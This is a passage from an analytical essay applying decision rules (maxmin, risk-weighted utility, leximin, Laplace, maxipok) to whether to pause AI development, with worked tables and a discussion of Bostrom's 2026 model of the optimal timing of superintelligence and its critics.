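Now suppose an analyst treats "AI development after the pause" as a single outcome and scores it first, using the gloomier estimate of 0.95 from the forecaster worried about AI. The analyst then multiplies this by the gloomier estimate for the delay, 0.82, to get 0.779, and the recommendation switches to proceeding. Neither forecaster believes that number, which combines one's pessimism about AI with the other's pessimism about everything else.

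### The same trouble for risk-weighted utility

Grouping also affects Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which the earlier beach calculation used. One version of the theory squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. With a 30% chance of uncontrollable AI, proceeding is worth 0.7² × 100 = 49. Pausing is worth 60 before the split but 0.75² × 80 = 45 after it, so proceeding then ranks higher.

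Scoring each lump with its own risk-weighted value instead of its plain average does not avoid this, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show in *Risk writ large*. Their example is a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. The chance of getting at least 1 is two-thirds and the chance of getting 2 is one-third, so squaring these chances gives a risk-weighted value of 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are lumped together, 0 and 1 are equally likely within the lump, so its risk-weighted value is (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble is then a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth only 1/4 + (1/9)(7/4) = 4/9. Maxmin would at least pass this test, because scoring each lump by its minimum preserves the overall minimum.

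Thoma and Weisberg use this to attack one of the main arguments for Buchak's theory, a puzzle published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Buchak's theory allows it if, for example, nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and probabilities are squared. The certain million then has a value of 1, and the first gamble has a value of 0.9901.

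But a million dollars, like Jones's convertible, can lead to many different lives. Its owner may still fall ill, get sued or lose everything in a financial crash. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each amount of money with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the million is worth 1. The "certain" million then scored about 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory recommended the gamble, which most people don't prefer.

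With the curves narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.1, the popular pattern came back after a small increase in risk-avoidance. But a person with such narrow expectations would have to be sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck wouldn't cancel out the value of the million.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that the theory applies only to the grand world, and gives two answers. The first is that bell curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so the possible lives with it should cluster around a high value with a thin tail of bad ones, while those without it should have a thin tail of good ones. With lopsided curves, and $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, the theory recovers the popular preferences at standard deviations up to 0.17. This allows about a 0.3% chance that life with the million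 falls below 0.5, which is far more believable than twenty decimal places.

The second answer is that people should take a thought experiment as given. Someone who responds to a trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted the setup, and neither has someone who worries about lawsuits in Allais's imagined choice, where the million is certain.

I find the second answer convincing as a defense of the theory, but it doesn't help with a pause, because nobody can stipulate that a paused world is worth exactly 60. The first answer does apply, but it is demanding, because a risk-avoidant official would need to know the shape of the distribution of futures under each policy, including how thick the bad tail is, before the theory could give reliable advice.

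Thoma and Weisberg also consider letting people set the horizon for themselves. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that the outcomes at whatever horizon a person chooses count as final, like black boxes whose contents do not matter. An official could then declare "paused world" final and score it 60. Thoma and Weisberg object that this makes the advice depend heavily on framing, because the same person will care about those contents in other decisions. For example, an official who ignores the possibility of a pandemic when scoring the pause may consider it when deciding whether to fund vaccine research.

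### How much detail a pause needs

Savage left the choice of small world to judgment, and later writers have tried to narrow that choice. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, would instead restrict the use of Bayesian decision theory itself, in which a person maximizes expected utility using personal probabilities and updates them on new evidence. Economists commonly treat this theory as the rational way to make any choice, which Binmore compares to using Euclid's geometry to draw very large triangles on a round earth.

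In Binmore's account, a world is small if people can consider in advance every situation they might face. They imagine each piece of evidence that could arrive, ask what they would then believe, and adjust their judgments until they are consistent. Their probabilities result from this process. Binmore cites Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. Savage's original passage is milder, because he uses those words for looking before leaping when people carry it to extremes, and goes on to say that the principle is still the proper subject of the theory.

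The adjusting is useful even to someone who can't finish it. Suppose an analyst scores the paused world at 60, then splits it into a 75% chance of scoring 72 and a 25% chance of scoring 0, which averages 54. Either the 60 or one of the detailed judgments has to change, and the analyst learns something by working out which. Splitting an outcome is a good way to check its score, even if the final table uses the coarse version.

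For AI, though, nobody can work through everything that a decade of research might reveal. If Binmore is right, it then helps little that splitting a scenario leaves expected utility unchanged, because there may be no trustworthy probabilities to average with. He also doubts that a set of probabilities, like the one Gilboa and Schmeidler use, is the right replacement, since people who fail to reconcile their judgments have no reason to end up with anything so tidy.

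Binmore himself proposes keeping the old probabilities and putting bounds on the new ones. An analyst who gave controllable AI a 70% chance, and only later thought of someone using it to start a war, would know only that the chance of such a war is between 0 and 70%. Binmore would then evaluate policies using an average of the two bounds. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 35% and the geometric average, which he finds more attractive, is 0. The result therefore depends heavily on the kind of average, and the ordinary average also depends on the probability first given to controllable AI.

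Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, considers people who suspect that their description of a problem has left something out. They value a policy that seems to yield a good outcome in every state less than the outcome itself. Modica's model moves the policy's value part of the way toward a neutral level, and moves it further the less they trust their description. With a neutral level of 30 and a trust of 0.8, a pause that seems to guarantee 60 would count as 54. This is a sensible correction for a table with too little detail, but it also raises the value of policies that seem sure to be bad. The level of trust is also one more number that people would disagree about.

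Officials could also work through several small worlds side by side instead of choosing one, an approach the decision analyst Simon French favors. For a pause, this could mean one analysis in which AI is the main danger, another in which war and disease are, and perhaps a third that describes the pause in more detail. A policy that did well in all of them would be a safe choice. When the analyses lead to different policies, as they do here, officials at least learn which omission the advice depends on, though they still have to decide how much weight to give each analysis.

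Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, make Savage's theory less demanding in a different way. Savage's proof assumes that for every consequence there is an act that produces it in every state. In their example, a traveler chooses to fly and finds that the airline has canceled the flight. Savage's theory requires an imaginary act that brings the traveler to the destination by plane even in that state. The AI equivalent would be a policy that delivers safe advanced AI even in the state where nobody can control advanced AI.

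Gaifman and Liu prove that two acts with constant results are enough, as long as one is better than the other and people need utilities only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. They think this covers the choices a decision theory is for, which are between finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Officials can therefore use a short table without first scoring impossible futures, though the result doesn't determine which short table they should use.

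Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, come closest to a usable test. They compare someone who is aware of only some of the relevant facts and choices with someone who is aware of all of them, and ask when the first person's best choice would also be part of the second person's best plan. Both people maximize expected utility. Two conditions are enough:

- The facts the person considers are statistically independent of the ones the person leaves out.
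- Utility splits into a considered part and an omitted part, which combine by adding or, roughly speaking, by multiplying. The considered choice must not affect the omitted part.

If the two parts simply add, the first condition is unnecessary. Telling people about further possibilities may lead to better decisions when the conditions fail, but otherwise it only gives them more to calculate. Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent" and suggest that people with reason to think their model is incomplete may also need rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle.

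A pandemic during a pause fails the second condition if AI would have produced a vaccine, because the choice of policy then affects how deadly the pandemic is. War may fail both conditions, since a race to build AI could make war more likely and change who wins. Someone maximizing expected utility should therefore split "pause" at least far enough to show these two dangers, or make sure that its score already includes them. An asteroid strike that was equally likely and equally deadly under either policy, and independent of whether AI was controllable, would reduce both chances of survival by the same proportion, so leaving it out of an expected-utility table wouldn't change the choice.

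## Catastrophes that no policy can prevent

An asteroid that is equally deadly under every policy doesn't change which policy has the highest expected payoff, but it can determine which one maxmin recommends. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) illustrates this with vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. It could already have started in a remote galaxy and could arrive at any moment. Since extinction is therefore possible whatever people do, maxmin recommends the action that is best if extinction is coming. Bostrom says this implies that everyone ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he calls implausible.

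### A state that is fatal under every policy

Suppose we add vacuum decay to the AI-only frame, along with a policy of spending everything on a party, again with made-up payoffs. In this example, decay would arrive in a year, while uncontrollable AI would take several years to kill everyone, which leaves time for slightly more enjoyment.

| Policy | AI controllable | AI uncontrollable | Vacuum decay | Floor |
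|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Party | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Maxmin recommends the party, even though the party ruins the economy and is worth only 5 if the world survives. Without the party, maxmin recommends proceeding, because AI makes the world's last year 0.1 points better. The 59 points that a pause would save if AI is uncontrollable have no effect on the recommendation. If people would be a little happier in a paused world during that last year, maxmin would recommend pausing instead.

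Even the party wins only if there is an earliest date on which decay could arrive. If decay could come at any moment, all three scores approach 0 as its date gets closer to now. All three floors are then 0, so maxmin is indifferent, although the party is the best policy for every possible date of decay. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) show in *Characterizing cautious choice* that with infinitely many states, maxmin can even accept an option that does worse than another in every state. They don't think this is a flaw, because they see maxmin as a rule for avoiding disasters, not for finding the best option, but that defense is weak when nobody can avoid the disaster.

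Unlike maxmin, minimax regret still recommends the pause, because no policy can lose more than 0.8 points in the decay state. The ranking under maxmin expected utility is also unaffected if survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0. The chance of surviving decay is the same under every policy, so it multiplies all the expected payoffs by the same number. Maxmin expected utility stops ranking the policies only if the set of forecasts includes one in which decay is certain.

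### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable future

Bostrom's alternative is *maxipok*, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Vacuum decay lowers that probability equally for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Applied to a pause, maxipok resembles the earlier calculation that counted only survival, but with a single set of probabilities. In that example, the forecaster worried about AI would choose the pause and the one worried about other dangers would proceed, so maxipok cannot settle their dispute.

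An analyst would also have to include the chance of permanent stagnation, not just extinction, because Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes. A pause that never ended could therefore fail the test even if everyone lived comfortably.

Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, and it ignores differences between acceptable futures. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favors this government, even though the expected value would fall from 99 to 95 if an ordinary future is worth 100. Maxipok would be a safe guide if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, but Forethought argues that many futures could lie in between. Delaying advanced AI could give people more time to deliberate about irreversible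 decisions, which might make a pause worthwhile even if it didn't change the risk of extinction, but maxipok ignores this benefit.

### Why the number of disasters does not matter

The trouble with vacuum decay comes from conditions that look reasonable one at a time. The mathematician John Milnor studied them in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Maxmin is the only rule that satisfies all seven of these:

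- Ordering: the rule can compare any two policies, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Symmetry: the names of the policies and states make no difference.
- Domination: a policy that does better in every state is better.
- Continuity: if one policy is at least as good as another in a series of tables whose payoffs get closer and closer to those of a final table, it is at least as good in the final table too.
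- Row adjunction: adding a policy doesn't change how the others compare.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of a state, with the same payoffs, changes nothing.
- Convexity: a coin toss between two equally good policies is at least as good as either.

Minimax regret fails row adjunction, which is why adding the option to accelerate could change what it recommends. Column duplication applies only to exact copies of a state, so it is consistent with the previous section, where splitting a paused world into states with different payoffs changed what maxmin recommended.

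Symmetry and column duplication together have a surprising consequence.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Survive | Die | Die |
| B | Die | Survive | Survive |
| C | Survive | Survive | Die |

A and B each have the same outcome in state 2a as in state 2b, so an analyst comparing only these two policies can merge those states. Each policy then has one safe state and one fatal state, so the two are equally good by symmetry. B and C are also equally good, because swapping states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. By ordering, A and C must then be equally good, even though in state 2a everyone survives under C and dies under A, and the two policies have the same outcomes in the other states.

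Under maxmin, a policy that is fatal in two states out of three ranks no lower than one that is fatal in a single state. One state in which AI kills everyone and one in which a pandemic does are enough to produce the all-risks tie. Adding a hundred more of either kind does not strengthen the maxmin case for pausing or for proceeding.

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, designed their theory for *complete ignorance*, where no information gives any state a special status. Unlike Savage, they do not assume a fixed list of states. Under their theorem, discussed earlier, only a policy's best and worst outcomes count. One of the theorem's conditions is column duplication. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. For example,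 people who know nothing about the odds of uncontrollable AI should not become more worried about it because an engineer has divided it into ten kinds.

In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) get a similar result without using states. They assume that people know only which outcomes each action could have. Moderate outcomes therefore still don't affect the choice when we list outcomes instead of states.

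Convexity then removes the best outcome as well. By symmetry, a policy with payoffs of 0, 0 and 100 is as good as one with 0, 100 and 0. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of 0, 50 and 50, and by convexity it is at least as good as either. Halving the best payoff therefore doesn't make the policy worse. Repeating the step lowers that payoff to 25, then 12.5, and by continuity all the way to 0. Someone who accepts every condition must rank a policy with one wonderful possibility and one fatal one no higher than certain death.

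### When the conditions allow people to ignore the bad states

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows with a small example that Milnor's result has a hidden assumption.

| Option | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 20 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 |

Maxmin picks A2, which gives up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. Suppose that the bad state can yield only 0 or 1, and the good state only 10, 20 or 25. A firm might be in this position if its best result in a recession would be worse than its worst in a boom. The firm could then look only at the good state and choose A1 without violating any of Milnor's conditions.

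Symmetry is the only condition that compares payoffs across states, and it does so by swapping the states. These two states cannot be swapped because a payoff of 20 is impossible in the bad state.

If both states could yield all five payoffs, the firm could no longer ignore the bad state. By symmetry, an option that pays 10 in the bad state and 25 in the good state is as good as one that pays 25 in the bad state and 10 in the good state. But a firm that ignored the bad state would prefer the first, because it pays more in the good state.

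Puppe and Schlag prove that maxmin is again the only possible rule if the best possible outcome in each state is strictly better than the worst possible outcome in every other state. The states' payoff ranges must therefore share more than a single value. The proof also needs to assume, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do, that mixing every option with the same guaranteed payoff does not change the ranking. This lets Puppe and Schlag compress all the payoffs into the range that the states share, where Milnor's proof works.

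Puppe and Schlag do not discuss extinction or AI, so applying their result to the pace of AI is an inference. In the table with the party, payoffs in the decay state run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the lowest payoff in any other state is 1. If no other policy could move a payoff across that gap, an analyst can ignore decay under their conditions. Maxmin then recommends the pause, whose lowest remaining payoff is 60, compared with 5 for the party and 1 for proceeding.

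The gap is small, though, and exists only because uncontrollable AI left people several years to live. If it killed everyone within months, proceeding might score 0.4 in that state, less than the 0.9 from partying until decay arrives. The two ranges would then overlap, so ignoring decay while still counting uncontrollable AI would violate symmetry, and maxmin would again recommend the party. Puppe and Schlag's full theorem also requires the range for controllable AI to overlap with the decay range. Those ranges would overlap if some policy, such as using AI to fight a nuclear war, could kill everyone just as quickly.

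If every extinction scores exactly 0, however, the ranges only touch and the escape still works. It fails when policies make some difference to life before decay arrives and a preventable extinction could be worse than the best of those short lives. This is quite likely, since few people would rate being killed by AI as much better than being killed by vacuum decay.

Even when the escape is available, the conditions allow an analyst to ignore the bad states but do not require it. They equally allow ignoring the good states, so the analyst needs some other reason to ignore only the bad ones, such as thinking that vacuum decay is too far-fetched to count.

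Deleting the catastrophes that no policy can prevent does not break the tie between pausing and proceeding when all risks are considered. An analyst could delete vacuum decay and also the state in which uncontrollable AI coincides with a background threat, because both are fatal whether people pause or proceed. But proceeding would still be fatal if AI were uncontrollable, and pausing would still be fatal if a catastrophe struck that AI would have prevented.

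Some outcomes may be worse than extinction, a possibility Bostrom mentions but does not explore. If proceeding could lead to lasting misery worth −50, vacuum decay would no longer be its worst outcome, and maxmin would favor a pause for a serious reason. But if an equally bad fate could follow a pause, perhaps under a permanent dictatorship, the two options would tie again, at −50.

### Breaking ties with the next-worst outcome

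Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, describe a manager who assigns five tasks to five workers. In one assignment, the workers' satisfaction scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and no other assignment could raise the lowest score. A different assignment would raise the last two scores to 0.7 and leave the others unchanged, but maxmin ranks the two assignments equally. Researchers call this the *drowning effect*.

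The usual remedy is *leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, then the next-worst if those tie, and so on. If we add vacuum decay to the AI-only frame and score every extinction 0, the payoffs from worst to best are 0, 0 and 100 for proceeding and 0, 60 and 60 for pausing. Leximin recommends pausing because its second-worst payoff is higher. In the all-risks frame, the payoffs are 0, 0, 100 and 100 for proceeding and 0, 0, 60 and 60 for pausing. The two worst payoffs tie, and leximin recommends proceeding because its third-worst is higher.

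Leximin restores an answer, but that answer depends on how many fatal states are listed. Suppose an analyst splits "uncontrollable AI, no threat" into two kinds of uncontrollable AI with the same payoffs. Proceeding now is then fatal in three states and pausing in two, so leximin switches to the pause. If someone then splits "controllable AI, threat" into a war and a pandemic, leximin switches back. Because leximin violates column duplication, people can change its recommendation in their favor by splitting the fatal states of the policy they oppose.

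Fortemps and Pirlot also discuss *DiscriMin*, which compares the worst outcomes only among states where the two policies differ. It ignores a vacuum decay that is equally bad under both policies, and copying a state doesn't change its rankings. But it doesn't break the all-risks tie, because each policy is fatal in a state where the other is not. It can also rank policies inconsistently. If three policies score 80 and 40, 40 and 50, and 50 and 40 in two states, the second ties with both of the others, but the first beats the third by 80 to 50 in the only state where they differ.

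Ben Larbi and colleagues give another refinement, which breaks a tie between worst outcomes by comparing the best ones. The results differ a good deal:

| Tie-breaker | AI-only frame plus decay | All-risks frame | All-risks frame, one AI state split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Next-worst outcome (leximin) | Pause | Proceed | Pause |
| Worst outcome where policies differ (DiscriMin) | Pause | Tie | Tie |
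| Best outcome | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

None of these tie-breakers helps unless the tie is exact. If people's last year before decay is worth 0.2 with AI and 0.1 without it, all three recommend proceeding because of that difference alone. An analyst could round both scores to 0, but would have to decide how large a difference is too small to matter.

Maskin's paper helps explain why a better tie-breaker is hard to find. It introduces the condition that adding a state where all policies do equally well should not affect the choice. This would answer Bostrom's objection directly, but maxmin violates it, since adding vacuum decay turned a clear recommendation to pause into a tie. Leximin satisfies the condition, as does the *Laplace rule*, which treats all states as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest average payoff. Maskin shows that, combined with other standard conditions,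 this one leads to leximin if only the order of the outcomes matters and the chooser is at least slightly pessimistic. It leads to the Laplace rule if the sizes of the payoffs matter and the rule must be continuous.

But the Laplace rule's recommendation also depends on the number of states. In the all-risks frame, it recommends proceeding, which averages 50 against 30 for pausing. If an analyst divides uncontrollable AI into three kinds, each with and without a background threat, there are eight states, and the rule recommends pausing, which averages 30 against 25 for proceeding.

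Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that this problem is general. The argument with policies A, B and C shows that a rule without probabilities cannot satisfy symmetry, column duplication, row adjunction and consistent ordering while also ranking one policy above another whenever it does better in some state and worse in none. Maxmin violates this last requirement because it does not prefer C to A, leximin violates column duplication, and DiscriMin violates consistent ordering.

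Gustafsson would rather give up column duplication and look for a principled way to count states. One suggestion is to treat two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Gustafsson admits that this would probably produce a huge number of states. Almost any detail of how an AI system escapes control, or how a virus spreads, would matter to some conceivable policy, so an official would have to count an enormous number of states of both kinds before using leximin or Laplace to decide whether to pause.

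## Bostrom's 2026 timing model and the dangers that continue during a delay

In the tables so far, people who pause AI survive unless something like a war or a pandemic kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts the 170,000 people who die every day from disease, aging and other ordinary causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. If so, delaying it means more deaths, even if civilization is never in danger.

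### From Russian roulette to surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation is much more dangerous than a day of waiting, but success would bring many more years in better health. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a player who puts the gun down survives, so even a small chance of a bullet is a good reason to stop.

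Both comparisons allow for AI killing everyone, but they differ on what can happen if it isn't built. A roulette player who declines to play is safe, while a patient who declines treatment will die of the disease. Changing the comparison therefore changes the set of possible outcomes, because the status quo now includes deaths and hazards of its own.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

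(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, that risk would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom later said that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very risky.

The model maximizes expected years of life, counting only people alive now, so it is not a maxmin analysis. Plain maxmin would rule out launching at any risk above zero, because launching could leave people with 0 more years and not launching gives them 40. But the 40 is an average, like the 60 for a paused world. Even without superintelligence, some people will die tomorrow, and a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone next year. If an analyst listed those futures separately, the worst case would be near 0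 years for both policies.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the launch happen later, after safety research has made AI less dangerous. Each year of waiting costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people alive today, since 1/40 = 0.025. Write m₀ for this death rate, m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r for the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. Expected years of life are highest if people launch once the AI risk has fallen to:

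(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a threshold of 18.6%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, someone who starts at 20% should wait eight months, and someone who starts at 5% should launch immediately.

The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk fairly slowly. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 1.7 years if research cuts the risk by 90% a year and 3.9 years if research cuts it by 50% a year. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because so small a reduction isn't worth the deaths that would occur during a delay.

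That last result is not very stable. A discount rate of 3%, which gives distant years of life less weight, changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the advice is again to launch at once. If each extra year matters a little less the longer a person lives, the best delay is 4.4 years. Bostrom says such changes don't overturn the general finding that delays should usually be modest, and that is true for most of the settings he tries. But someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate and expects little from safety research could get almost any delay up to a generation, depending on these settings.

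A more detailed version of the model separates the years before the technology is ready from a deliberate pause afterward. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. The best policy in the model, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, and sometimes to speed up development beforehand.

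In another version of the model, people do not know the initial risk and learn about it from safety tests. Bostrom gives equal probability to seven values, from 1% to 99%, which average exactly 50%. If he had left out 99%, the average would have been about 42%. With equal weights, the starting estimate depends on which values are listed, as it does under the Laplace rule.

### Where the grid ends

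Bostrom calculates the best delay separately for each of these seven risks. Maxmin expected utility would instead treat them as a set of credible probabilities and rank policies by their lowest expected payoff across the set. Launching always has its lowest expected payoff at the highest risk in the set, while never launching gives 40 years whatever the AI risk.

If the highest probability in the set is 95%, launching now gives at worst 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years, which is more than the 40 years from never launching. If the highest is 99%, launching gives at worst 14 years, so the rule recommends never launching. The other six probabilities make no difference. Including an extreme value such as 99% therefore reverses the decision under maxmin expected utility, but in Bostrom's own calculation it only adds another column for readers who want it.

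Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI and, according to Bostrom, regard disaster as almost certain. An official who includes every serious opinion would have to include theirs, and so could not leave out a 99% chance of disaster as unreasonable.

If waiting is allowed, the highest risk in the grid still determines the best delay, but its exact value often matters less. The table uses the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for one figure that a reader corrected from 14.3 to 31.4 years. Bostrom's formula gives the corrected figure.

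| Yearly fall in AI risk | Grid ends at 80% | Grid ends at 95% | Grid ends at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Wait 16.9 years | Wait 58.1 years |
| 1% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 31.4 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.8 years | Wait 4.9 years |

With moderate progress, then, it hardly matters whether the worst credible risk is 95% or 99%, provided everyone agrees about the rate of progress. If even one credible forecaster thinks safety research will achieve nothing, maxmin must also evaluate every delay under that forecast. The worst case for any delay is then the highest risk with no progress, so the recommendation is the same as in the first row.

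### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the model for leaving out what people want. Under some settings, the model recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks a launch should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

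Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the online discussion of the paper, objecting that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform the decision whoever should make it. His reply is a better answer to the question of who should decide than to the objection about preferences. If people care much less about extra centuries than about their next few decades, valuing success at 1,400 years is too high, and the tolerable risk may be much lower than 97%.

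The length of the delay also depends heavily on the restriction to living people. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table recalculated the case with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, this time assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. The delay rose from eight months to 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom said he would not argue that the restriction is correct, only that it is worth working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethical view.

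The same reader pointed out that, because the model uses only the average, it would also support a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave 1,400 years each to the remaining 3%. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same.

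Another objection is that the list of outcomes is incomplete. In it, people live ordinary lives and die, live very long lives, or are all killed by AI. A commenter called cousin_it added a fourth possibility, in which a few powerful people control AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose such a life lasted 1,400 years and each year was as bad as a normal year is good. A 1% chance of servitude would then reduce the expected value of launching as much as a 2% chance of extinction. It would also lower the value of launching's worst outcome from 0 to −1,400. Maxmin would then clearly recommend against launching, unless something equally bad could happen without superintelligence.

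Several readers also asked why building superintelligence was the only way to avoid death. Longevity medicine might make progress without it, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, might let them wait. According to a reply that appears to be Bostrom's, progress in either would justify a longer delay, but a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order could still devastate the people alive now, even if humanity eventually recovered. The reply says that a much slower pace would be better if people could become safe both individually and collectively.

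### Counting only threats to civilization

Individual deaths account for most of the danger of waiting in Bostrom's calculation. If we count only catastrophes that would end civilization, each year of waiting is much less dangerous. Damon Binder built a minimal model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom cites among earlier work on the tradeoff. The model assumes that safe superintelligence would end the background risk of such catastrophes.

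Let S be the chance that civilization survives until the launch, and A the chance that the AI launched then is safe. The chance of a good future is S × A. Waiting one more year multiplies S by 1 − h, where h is the yearly background risk, and multiplies A by 1 + g, where g is the proportional improvement in the chance of a safe launch. Another year is worthwhile if:

(1 − h)(1 + g) > 1, or approximately g > h

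People should therefore wait until g, the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of a safe launch, has fallen to h, the yearly background risk. Suppose AI risk falls by 10% a year. When the risk is 50%, one year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, so g is 10%. When the risk is 1%, the same research raises that chance only from 99% to 99.1%, so g is about 0.1%. If h is also 0.1%, people should launch then. A rule based on the proportional fall in AI risk would give very different advice, because that fall stays at 10% a year and people would wait forever for it to drop to 0.1%.

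If the background risk h is constant and AI risk falls at rate r, it is best to launch when AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). This is Bostrom's formula with no deaths after a successful launch. The next table assumes that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly background risk | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Background risk during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.1% | 0.6% |
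| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% | 15% |
| 2.5% | 9 years | 19% | 20% |

The last row uses the ordinary death rate of individuals, so it nearly reproduces Bostrom's 9.4 years. With a 0.1% yearly chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe, the best delay is four times as long. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it if they disagree about which deaths to count against a delay.

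Over a delay of t years, the cumulative background risk is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. At h = 0.1% a year, that is 1% after 10 years, 4.9% after 50 and 9.5% after a century. With a constant risk, a permanent ban cannot be the best policy in Binder's model, since some catastrophe will eventually end civilization. This accumulation does not affect plain maxmin. If a fatal catastrophe is possible on any day, a one-week pause has the same worst case as a 1,000-year pause.

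### Early estimates of the background risk

Nick Beckstead made one of the first attempts to quantify this comparison, in a 2015 post for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, or about 0.165 points a year. If safe AI arrived five years earlier and ended those other dangers, it would reduce the chance of extinction from them by 0.82 points.

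The speed-up would therefore be worthwhile unless it raised the AI risk from 5% to more than 5.82%. Beckstead did not estimate the increase, but he gave an example in which faster AI would make people slightly safer. If 20 extra years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each year would reduce it by 0.125 percentage points, which is less than the 0.165 points from ending the other dangers a year sooner.

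He had little confidence in the survey's numbers, and expected people who attend a conference on catastrophes to be unusually worried about them. The even spread is also doubtful. If AI were due to arrive in 2050 and a dangerous new technology in 2060, getting AI five years earlier would not reduce the danger from that technology, because AI would have arrived first anyway.

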